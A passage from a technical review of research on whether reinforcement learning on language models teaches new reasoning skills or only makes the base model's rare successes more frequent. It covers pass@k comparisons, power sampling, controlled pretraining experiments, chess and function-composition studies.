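Most of the base model's rare successes on these problems were therefore genuine. But the check covers only a few dozen problems and mostly a small model, so it can't rule out that guessing matters more in the 32B comparison or on AIME 2025. The programming results answer the objection better, because guessing rarely works in programming and the curves still cross. Guessing probably explains part of the crossing in mathematics, but not the pattern as a whole.

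*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) deals with guessing differently, by counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its tries. With a threshold of 20%, the base model in the two-problem example would get credit for neither problem, and the trained model would get credit for A. This is a sensible measure of reliability, but it ignores rare successes, and the dispute is about whether the base model has those.

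### Getting the gain without training

If training mostly makes good answers more frequent, other ways of favouring them should bring a similar gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found one that changes only how they sample from the model, with no training or reward.

Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole responses in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power. If one response is twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect on each token separately, which can give a different result. Suppose a model writes "ab" 40% of the time, "ba" 30% and "bb" 30%. Power sampling would pick "ab", the likeliest response, 61% of the time. At the corresponding low temperature, the model chooses the first letter before the second. Because 60% of its responses originally began with "b", it now strongly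 favours that letter and writes "ab" only 16% of the time.

Exact power sampling would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses, so the algorithm approximates it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, returns to a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. The algorithm then keeps or rejects the new version, depending on how probable the old and new versions are under the base model. It repeats the rewrite and this decision ten times before moving on to the next block, and it never checks whether an answer is correct.

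On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 78.5% after GRPO training. Power sampling from the base model scored 74.8%, which recovers 87% of the gain from GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, or two thirds of the gain. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling recovered 86% of the gain and low temperature 54%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat the GRPO models, whose GRPO training covered only mathematics.

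Power sampling also avoided the usual loss of variety. On MATH500, it outperformed the GRPO model when each had more than one try, and it matched the base model at high *k*. However, it used about nine times as many tokens per answer.

These results are strong evidence that much of the gain from a short training run on familiar kinds of problems is amplification, because the sampler uses only the base model's own probabilities. They are weaker evidence about hard problems, where the most likely reasoning may be wrong, in which case favouring it would not help. Power sampling also beat GRPO by ten points on MATH500 with a small Phi-3.5 model, but GRPO had barely improved that model, so we can learn little from the comparison about successful training.

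### Counting gains and losses

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, extended the comparison to as many as 8,192 tries on mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. For each question, they recorded whether only the starting model, only the trained model, both or neither solved it at least once. Most of their starting models had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses, so they were not base models.

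Wu and colleagues found that losses outnumbered gains in every model they tested. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was trained for an unusually long time, solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. The percentages below are calculated from their reported counts.

| Trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost | Gained, as a share of those missed before | Lost, as a share of those solved before |
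|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

The raw counts make training look more destructive than it was, because the starting models had solved more questions than they had missed and so could lose more than they could gain. For four of the six models, a missed question was clearly more likely to become solvable than a solved one was to drop out. Chance also matters, since a question with a very low success rate may be solved in one model's samples but not in the other's. The imbalance for ProRL is far too large to be due to chance, but a split of 16 to 23 could easily be.

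Amplification alone would also not produce these losses. Wu and colleagues point out that if an update follows the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, applied to each question separately, it never makes a correct response less likely, so pass@k cannot fall at any *k*. In the two-problem example, such an update would improve B along with A, or at least leave B unchanged.

The losses must therefore have another cause, most likely that all questions share the same weights, so a change that helps with one can hurt another. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* offers some evidence for this. It found that practising questions the model already solved fairly often could produce larger drops in pass@256. It also argues that a model may have learned something even if its total falls, because the losses can hide new successes.

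Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and, separately, with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. SFT maintained or raised pass@256 on all six mathematics test sets, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 41% with one try and the SFT model 36%, but with 256 tries the SFT model scored 67% and the DAPO model 55%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses scored higher than its base model at every number of tries they tested. These small models evidently had room to learn more. Imitation gives a model reasoning that it would have to find by itself in reinforcement learning on its own rollouts.

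### How much depends on the test

A single well-reasoned success shows that the base model can solve a problem, but even a long run of failures doesn't rule it out. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 consecutive failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

The choice of *k* can therefore reverse the conclusion. On a set of dice puzzles, ProRL's earlier version solved everything within 32 tries. Its starting model solved none in four tries, 36% in 256 and all of them in 8,192, so a comparison that stopped at 256 would have suggested that training had added a new skill. (The figures are noisy. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tries the starting model's score jumped from 54% to 86%, when doubling the number of independent tries should have brought it to 79% at most.) *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that the set of unsolved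 problems stops changing much once the sample is large enough, but a few hundred tries were not enough here. On another puzzle, which involves planning how to move boxes, the trained model still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 tries. That is better evidence that training extended what the model can solve, though the starting model might still solve more of these puzzles with even more tries.

Apparent losses also depend on *k*. If training left problem B with a success rate of 0.1% instead of zero, pass@100 would be 55%, and with 10,000 tries the loss would almost disappear. Someone who asks only a few times will almost never see an answer this rare, but further training could still find and reinforce it.

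A model can also seem to gain an ability when it has only learned the expected answer format. When a puzzle asked for a palindrome such as "khgaghk", the starting model often put spaces between the letters, and the checker rejected those answers. ProRL had been trained on this collection of puzzles and had learned the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats, so their results differ from the scores ProRL's developers reported.

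Base models are especially prone to such errors. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites them as a reason to test base models with many samples. It also reports that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raise scores on MATH500. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples to keep their comparison fair. If leaving them out lowered the base models' scores, the curves would have crossed even earlier with the examples included.

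The biggest limit of this evidence is the scale of the training. None of these comparisons includes a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the GRPO run that Yue and colleagues followed lasted 450 steps, against 10,400 for R1-Zero. ProRL trained for much longer, but it has only 1.5 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that short runs on small open models mostly amplify what the base model can already do and lose some of its rare solutions. They do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, and Yue and colleagues attribute their findings to current methods and suggest larger runs and better exploration. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a standard run needs outside help, such as a sequence of gradually harder problems, to solve problems on which every rollout fails.

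## What happens when researchers choose the pretraining data themselves?

Many comparisons between base and trained models use the Qwen family, and Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a major confounder. If a Qwen model starts to solve a new type of problem during reinforcement learning, it may have learned the method during the run, or it may have been trained on thousands of worked examples in pretraining but rarely used the method. Sampling from the base model can show that it rarely used the method, but not whether it had learned the method in pretraining.

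Even when a model's pretraining data is published, it often runs to trillions of tokens, which makes it hard to measure how much of the text teaches mathematical reasoning, as the blog post *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) points out. Several groups have therefore pretrained their own models on data they chose. These models are small, but the researchers know what data each one was trained on before reinforcement learning began.

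### Three ways to write a solution

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems. The solutions are short Python functions in TinyGSM, code marked with special tags in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary English in OpenMathInstruct2. A script can tell the three formats apart, so the researchers could track how often a model used each one.

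They then trained the models on GSM8K questions with a reward for correct answers. Most runs used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to estimate how well a response will score. A 150M-parameter model pretrained on all three formats took less than one of the run's ten passes through the questions to switch almost entirely to TinyGSM-style code. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period.

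The model also lost some variety. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of the run, although the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples rose by about 5 points. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some English solutions and kept pass@64 stable, and accuracy on a single try was about the same. But the stronger penalty did not prevent the takeover under GRPO.

The winning format depended on the size of the model:

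| Solved problems in pretraining | Winner in the 150M model | Winner in the 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM | English |
| All three | TinyGSM | English |

The format that was most common at the start did not always become dominant. In the first row, the 150M model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but the TinyGSM format ended up dominant. In the last row, English ended up dominant even though it was the 1B model's least common format at the start.

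Accuracy at the start was a better guide to which format the model would end up using, but it was also sometimes wrong. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in the 150M model's pretraining, the initial mix of formats hardly changed and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. This time, though, reinforcement learning moved the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and overall accuracy dropped. The 1B model that switched to English also abandoned a format that had been more accurate at the start.

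The theorem about mixtures of fixed policies predicts that the less accurate format disappears. But in a real network the policies are not fixed, and training can improve accuracy in one format faster than in another. Faster improvement in English could explain why the 1B model switched to it, since Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to solve problems in words. It does not explain well the run in which accuracy dropped, which they treat as a training failure.

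Reinforcement learning did more than change which format the models used. After training on GSM8K, a 1B model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH500, which has harder problems. A model that had seen neither TinyGSM nor OpenMathInstruct1 gained about as much, so the improvement can't come only from abandoning those datasets' code formats. Models gained less if their pretraining data contained little that resembled the harder problems. The model that had seen only TinyGSM's solved problems rose from 4.8% to 9.6%.

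The update rule also mattered. Zhao and colleagues tried expert iteration, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and imitates them with SFT. It shifted the formats only mildly and gave lower accuracy than PPO. They suspect the shift was mild because each round started from the original base model, whereas PPO builds on its previous updates.

### How much does a model need to have seen?

*Echo Chamber* varied the form of the solutions, while Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular setting. Their word problems can present the same arithmetic as a story about animals in a zoo or about schools in a city. They pretrained 100M-parameter models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus school problems with only two operations, which made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. They then applied reinforcement learning using both settings equally, for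 every number of operations.

Models with 0% or 0.1% exposure to short school problems in pretraining failed to learn the longer ones, while models with 1% exposure learned problems of up to 20 operations. Pretraining included no long school problems, but the models with 1% exposure had learned to chain operations from the zoo problems and had picked up the vocabulary of schools from the short school problems. Guessing can't explain the result, because an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

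The amount of exposure needed depends on what the examples contain, so 1% is not a general threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and in another experiment 0.1% was enough. In that experiment, the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of lengths, and the model improved on them even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

It's also unclear whether the percentage or the absolute amount matters. Zhang and colleagues pretrained on 10 billion tokens, so 1% is about 100 million. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 1% would be 59 billion tokens, whereas 100 million tokens would be less than 0.002%. If the absolute amount matters, a large model could have enough exposure to many obscure behaviours for reinforcement learning to build on.

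In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, the paper that the blog post accompanies, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how early in pretraining reinforcement learning starts to work. They pretrained a 1B-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained separate copies of each checkpoint with reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

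When the model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%. The prompt is unlikely to explain the low starting score, since the researchers gave the checkpoints eight worked examples when testing them before any further training. From 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards, direct reinforcement learning did about as well on a single try as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning, even though the directly trained model had never been trained on the reference solutions.

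The 18% is a best case, however, because *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* ran the early checkpoints with four random seeds and reported the best one. At 4 billion tokens, a good and a bad seed had nearly identical training reward curves, but the bad one barely improved on the test and its pass@32 fell. A rising training reward is therefore weak evidence that such an early model has learned to reason.

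Direct reinforcement learning was less successful on the harder MATH problems, where it improved on the checkpoints by 5 to 10 points but stayed behind SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data, started and finished higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning, gained much more and caught up with SFT. The extra tokens enlarged the dataset by only a fifth, so their subject matter probably made most of the difference.

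Sampling more rollouts per question did not make up for weaker preparation before reinforcement learning. The researchers compared 5 and 64 rollouts per question, including on questions that the base model solved at most 8 times in 64. The model learned more from each question with 64 rollouts, but final accuracy was usually about the same in both settings.

Pretraining on more of the relevant data can shrink the gain from reinforcement learning, because a model that has mastered a task has little left to learn. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of problems with 8 to 10 operations in pretraining, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the model gained most when the share was 20%, improving by more than 22 points of pass@128. When the share was 50%, it scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning but gained less.

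They also divided a fixed amount of computing power between midtraining and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Giving 20% to reinforcement learning produced the best single-try results on problems of that length, but using 80% was better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Midtraining gives the model examples to imitate, but practice on its own attempts seems to matter more for problems longer than those examples.

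### Does SFT cause the loss of variety?

Bansal and colleagues propose an explanation for the disagreement about pass@k. When they ran reinforcement learning after SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, much as Yue and colleagues had found at larger *k*. When they skipped SFT, both rose. They conclude that the loss of variety comes largely from SFT. The model has already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so reinforcement learning can only refine them.

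This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross in Qwen base models that had no separate SFT stage. Zhao and colleagues also skipped SFT, and pass@64 still fell. But their pretraining data included solved problems generated from GSM8K's training questions, the same questions they later used for reinforcement learning, so their models had in effect received SFT during pretraining. The same may be true of Qwen, but outsiders can't check.

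Bansal and colleagues also describe the rise in pass@32 as an expansion of what the model can do, and suggest that the model discovers new reasoning paths. But amplification alone can raise pass@32. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 15% to 97%. Distinguishing expansion from amplification would require a comparison at much larger *k*.

### Chess as a test case

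Chess lets researchers examine a model's individual choices, because a program can list every legal move and check which is best. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. For reinforcement learning, they used chess puzzles and gave a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

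The researchers wanted to know whether pretraining loss predicts the result of reinforcement learning. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in games it has not seen. They ran reinforcement learning from 36 checkpoints of four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and fitted the formula

pass@1 = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − 20)

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, in arithmetic operations. The first term is the score after 10²⁰ operations. The second adds a fixed gain for every tenfold increase in *C*, and that gain is larger for models pretrained on more tokens.

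Lower loss almost always went with higher scores. The absolute rank correlation between the two was 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning considered and 0.99 at the largest. Over this range, more reinforcement learning did not erase the differences left by pretraining.

Shen and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time and predicting its scores from the model size and the number of pretraining tokens. The typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model and predicted their scores from the smaller models' runs, the error grew to nearly 5 points. Someone who used the formula for a model a thousand times larger would have little idea how large the error would be. The straight-line gain must eventually level off, since no score can exceed 100%.

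Pretraining loss predicts how well a model will play, but not which moves will become most probable. To study how these probabilities change, Shen and colleagues calculated the probability a 50M-parameter model gave each legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over 128 written-out lines of reasoning. On easy test puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often reinforced a wrong top-ranked move while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

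The test puzzles were not part of training, so the model could not have been rewarded for those wrong moves. Its preference for them must have carried over from other positions. This may explain why pass@1 rose in the larger models while pass@16 stayed nearly flat, since the models improved on some puzzles but came to prefer wrong moves more strongly on others.

Shen and colleagues describe the unlikely correct moves as nearly absent before reinforcement learning, but a move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 16 tries about half the time. Making such a move more likely amplifies something the model already does. A solution that needs three such moves in a row, however, would appear only about once in 15,600 tries. Reinforcement learning on chess could therefore produce new combinations of rare moves, but the evidence on single moves does not show that it did.

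Reinforcement learning made the model more decisive on average, but the size of the change also varied widely from one position to the next, more than the success of power sampling might suggest. Shen and colleagues raised all the move probabilities from before reinforcement learning to the single power that brought them closest to the probabilities after it. This removed only 17% of the difference between the two sets.

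### From small models to large ones

All of these experiments suggest that pretraining on relevant data improves the results of reinforcement learning, up to the point where little is left to learn. They are less consistent about which behaviour will become dominant, and this looks harder to predict than overall performance. In *Echo Chamber*, the same pretraining mixtures led to one dominant behaviour at 150 million parameters and another at 1 billion, so a small model can be a poor guide to how a larger one trained on the same data will behave.

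Some evidence suggests that those predictions hold outside chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1B language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and ran SFT and reinforcement learning from 14 checkpoints. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted higher scores, and more pretraining was associated with faster improvement. They did not repeat the analysis of individual choices, so the evidence for the split between easy and hard problems comes only from chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* tested a 7B Qwen model on chess and found that several measurements taken after SFT predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. However, the researchers did not control Qwen's pretraining data.

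These experiments still differ widely from the training of the largest models in both scale and data. Bansal and colleagues used at most 60 billion pretraining tokens, about 1% of Olmo 3's total, and say that testing their results at the largest scale is essential. Their data also contained an unusually large share of mathematics. The formats in *Echo Chamber* are easy to tell apart, whereas ordinary web text blends thousands of styles. A large model might converge on a mixture of styles that no script could classify.

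In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tried to extend a result from a toy domain to a released model. They pretrained a small network to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to the right letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems step by step. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 tries each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 tries by merging several rules into one valid step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

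Whether such shortcuts appeared depended on how pretraining had arranged the basic steps. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B when it simplified logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could produce shortened solutions within 16 tries, although the starting model had rarely produced them in 1,024. This gives some support to the toy experiments, but the Qwen result is harder to interpret because nobody outside Alibaba knows which simplifications the model saw in pretraining.

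## When does reinforcement learning produce a skill that was not there?

To produce a new skill, outcome-based training needs some way for the model to earn its first reward. Researchers have tried longer runs, easier versions of the task, credit for partly correct answers, and worked solutions from a stronger model. Defenders of the amplification view reply in every case that the skill was very rare rather than absent, and that its parts came from pretraining. This reply is more convincing for some experiments than for others.

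### Longer runs

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known argument for long runs. Researchers at Nvidia took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that already imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and trained it on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. *BroRL* (2025) reports that the second version's progress stalled at 3,000 steps. By comparison, the GRPO run that Yue and colleagues followed was 450 steps long.

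Wu and colleagues list several safeguards that ProRL used to keep the answers varied over such a long run. It discarded groups of answers that all received the same reward, loosened the upper limit on probability gains, and added a KL penalty, periodically replacing the penalty's reference model.

ProRL's developers reported puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many answers they sampled, while the trained model solved every one. Wu and colleagues retested some of these puzzles with larger samples. In one kind, the task is to colour 20 connected points so that no two neighbours match. ProRL solved 88% of these colouring puzzles on the first try and all of them within eight tries. The starting model solved none in two tries, 29% in 256 and 90% in 4,096.

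On this puzzle, the amplification side is right that the model occasionally succeeded before reinforcement learning. But that doesn't explain why the improvement was so large. Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL learned to carry out familiar operations together reliably. For example, if a model's chance of picking a suitable colour for each point rises from 70% to 99%, its chance of colouring all 20 correctly rises from about one in 1,250 to 82%.

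The early rewards probably came from easier puzzles. On a standard version of the colouring task, the starting model succeeded on 14% of attempts and solved 96% of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts, so almost every group of 16 would have included a correct solution to reinforce.

More steps eventually stopped helping. *BroRL* continued training the stalled model in two ways. With 16 rollouts per prompt, its scores stagnated and then fell over 134 hours. With 512 rollouts per prompt, it passed the other run's final scores in mathematics, code and puzzles after 98 hours. Large groups matter most when successes are rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 40% of groups of 512 contain a success, compared with fewer than 2% of groups of 16. (Bansal and colleagues found little benefit from larger groups, but they went no higher than 64 rollouts, on models at a much earlier stage.)

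### Combining known functions

It's hard to rule out that ProRL's puzzles resemble something in the pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues designed a task to avoid this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels or rotating its letters, and gave each a meaningless name such as "func_16". They first taught the functions one at a time to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model saw each function's definition while it wrote worked answers. The researchers then deleted the definitions and trained the model on the correct answers with SFT, so it had to remember what each name meant.

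The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), again without definitions. To make sure that the test combinations were new, they split the functions into two sets, training the model on combinations from one and testing it on combinations from the other. The model had learned every function separately, but it had never been rewarded for combining the test functions, and it could not have seen these combinations in pretraining because the function names were arbitrary.

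Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Training on pairs led to 64% accuracy on unseen pairs. It also raised accuracy on chains longer than any the model had practised, from 5% to about 30% for three functions and from 1% to 15% for four.

On problems that chained five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more tries, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues think the earlier result came partly from using tests on which base models already did well, so training gave them little incentive to learn anything new.

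The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through SFT solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of functions, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. The string training did not help a model that had not learned the basics.

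Yuan and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same pairs of functions. The model repeatedly generated answers and trained on the correct ones. It scored only 15% on unseen pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. An AI judge reviewed the answers to three-function problems and found that the SFT model ignored the combination altogether in more than half of them, for instance by working through just one function. The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs never did this, and most of its errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

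One plausible cause is that a model can sometimes get the right answer without applying a function. A function that deletes repeated neighbouring letters leaves most short strings unchanged, so an answer that ignores it will often be correct. SFT on correct answers teaches the model this shortcut. Reinforcement learning also rewards the shortcut when it works, but penalises it when it fails. The experiment does not isolate this cause, though *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found a similar plateau when a small model with known pretraining data was trained to imitate its own successful attempts.

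SFT can still teach a model to combine functions. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), SFT on examples of combined functions gave about 40% accuracy on chains of four, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Without the SFT, reinforcement learning on such chains stayed below 3%, even with twice as many training tokens. Yuan and colleagues had avoided this problem by starting with pairs. Even if a model solves a pair in only 5% of attempts, more than half of its groups of sixteen attempts will contain a success.

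Supporters of the amplification view can reasonably reply that Llama could surely handle nested functions before the experiment, because its pretraining included a great deal of code. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples that each used a single function, which may have taught it to treat every problem as using only one. Reinforcement learning on pairs would in that case have restored a hidden ability, much as training on one label restored the accuracy of the model that played Alice and Bob. This would explain why the starting model so often ignored the combination, and why reinforcement learning also helped with functions outside the practice set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model combine skills it was not combining, but weaker evidence that the model learned how to combine them from scratch.

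### Does the model need to have seen a combination before?

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. Its task chains together several algebra problems, each of which depends on the previous answer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when SFT had included some two-part chains, but none when SFT had covered only the separate skills. However, training began with the longer chains, where a model that had never combined two problems would rarely succeed. The two findings may therefore differ because of how often the first attempts earned a reward.

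Training on skills separately is usually not enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, each in isolation, and found strong gains on each skill but unreliable gains on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found much the same with operations on data structures. In the string experiment, too, training on single functions barely helped with chains.

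The structure of a combination also affects how easily models learn it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models could solve larger puzzles and use tree shapes they had not practised. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with some lopsided trees of the same depth.

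### Partial credit and sudden learning

Programming offers another way to get a first reward, because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this in DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the game, so the pretraining data could not have contained solutions in it. The problems they studied most closely require a program to recognise tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours.

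A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these problems in 128 tries at each, and training it with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward did not help. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with complete solutions still extremely rare. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all 100 held-out problems.

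As with ProRL's puzzles, the model may have succeeded on rare occasions before training. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems and failed them all, its average success rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,300, at 95% confidence. It probably also wrote some correct programs during the long flat stretch. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350 correct programs over 450 steps.

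The sudden jump also does not show that the language model discovered something at that moment, because simply amplifying a rare success would produce a similar curve, with a long plateau and a sharp rise. In the softmax model of one successful and one failing behaviour, the success rate *p* grows at a rate proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)², so it takes more than eight times as long to climb from 0.1% to 1% as from 1% to 50%.

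The model did not start to learn from the pass-or-fail reward alone. Partial credit let it build on programs that were nearly right until some were completely right. To explain where the parts of the skill came from, proponents of the amplification view can fairly point out that the prompt explained the new language and that the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science. In practice, though, a developer who sampled 128 answers per problem before training would have seen no sign of a skill that the model later mastered.

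Partial credit does not always work. On a harder set of Manufactoria problems, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier tasks can replace partial credit, but only some tasks help. Learning to recognise patterns in tapes prepared the model for the colour-sequence problems, but practice on equally difficult problems that treated the colours as digits did not.

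DELTA also includes programs that simulate bouncing balls. Sun and colleagues trained the model on six separate skills, such as handling gravity or a moving box. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these skills, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues think this went better than in *OMEGA* because a programmer can often join two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new approach. The model still solved almost none of the problems that did need a new approach, such as recognising starting positions that make the motion repeat forever.

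In mathematics, a worked solution can serve a similar purpose to test cases in programming. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on problems it had failed to solve in 64 tries. A copy of the same model compared each attempt with a human-written solution and graded its progress from 1 to 5. The model in training never saw the solution, so the new information from people reached it only through the score. This prepared the model for later pass-or-fail training better than imitating the solutions or ordinary GRPO did.

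### Help from a stronger model

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives the model solutions to imitate. In each of three rounds, the model first makes 256 attempts at each problem, to identify the problems it rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these. The first model trains on those solutions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then on problems of suitable difficulty through reinforcement learning (GRPO). Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem in all 256 tries, 226 became solvable.

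This does differ from ordinary training, but three problems weaken it as evidence about reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't include a run with only the SFT steps, so the teacher's solutions may account for much of the gain. Some of the 226 cases are probably due to luck in resampling. The figures for one Qwen model also conflict, since the published pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems but the count lists 86.

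The starting scores are also strangely low. In the study, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores 15% on MATH500 with one try, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 94% for an older 7-billion-parameter one. A tight length limit or a mismatch in answer format could cause such a low score. If so, some of the apparent new ability may be only that the model finishes its answer within the limit or writes it in the expected format.

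### What larger runs might do

All of these experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the main runs. DELTA's jump came after about 550 steps, or 420,000 rollouts. R1-Zero, a much larger and older model, trained on more than twelve times as many rollouts.

Leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish the number of steps or rollouts in their reinforcement learning runs. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training now takes up more than half of these two companies' compute, so their runs are very likely much larger than the academic ones. But the estimate doesn't give the size of any single run, since the total also covers experiments and many separate models.

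There are good reasons to doubt that the limits found in small experiments apply to such runs. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per rollout has about a 34% chance of appearing in 420,000 rollouts, but would appear about five times on average in R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Longer training also helps, because each gain makes the next success more likely. Someone who stopped DELTA's final stage after 400 steps would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

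Scaling up training does not automatically help, though. Sun and colleagues note that a hard problem may need hundreds or thousands of steps of practice, and that a large mixed dataset gives each problem little practice. A run with ten times as many rollouts and ten times as many problems gives each problem no more attempts than before. *BroRL* also found that simply continuing a stalled run made the model worse.

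Reinforcement learning does not inherently require a pretrained model. Yuan and colleagues point to older systems that learned new skills from scratch, such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Self-play provides rewards from the start, since even a beginner wins some games against an equally weak opponent. But a language model attempting a hard proof has no such opponent, and without easier problems or partial credit it may fail every time and get no reward.

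## Why do Qwen and Llama respond differently to the same training?

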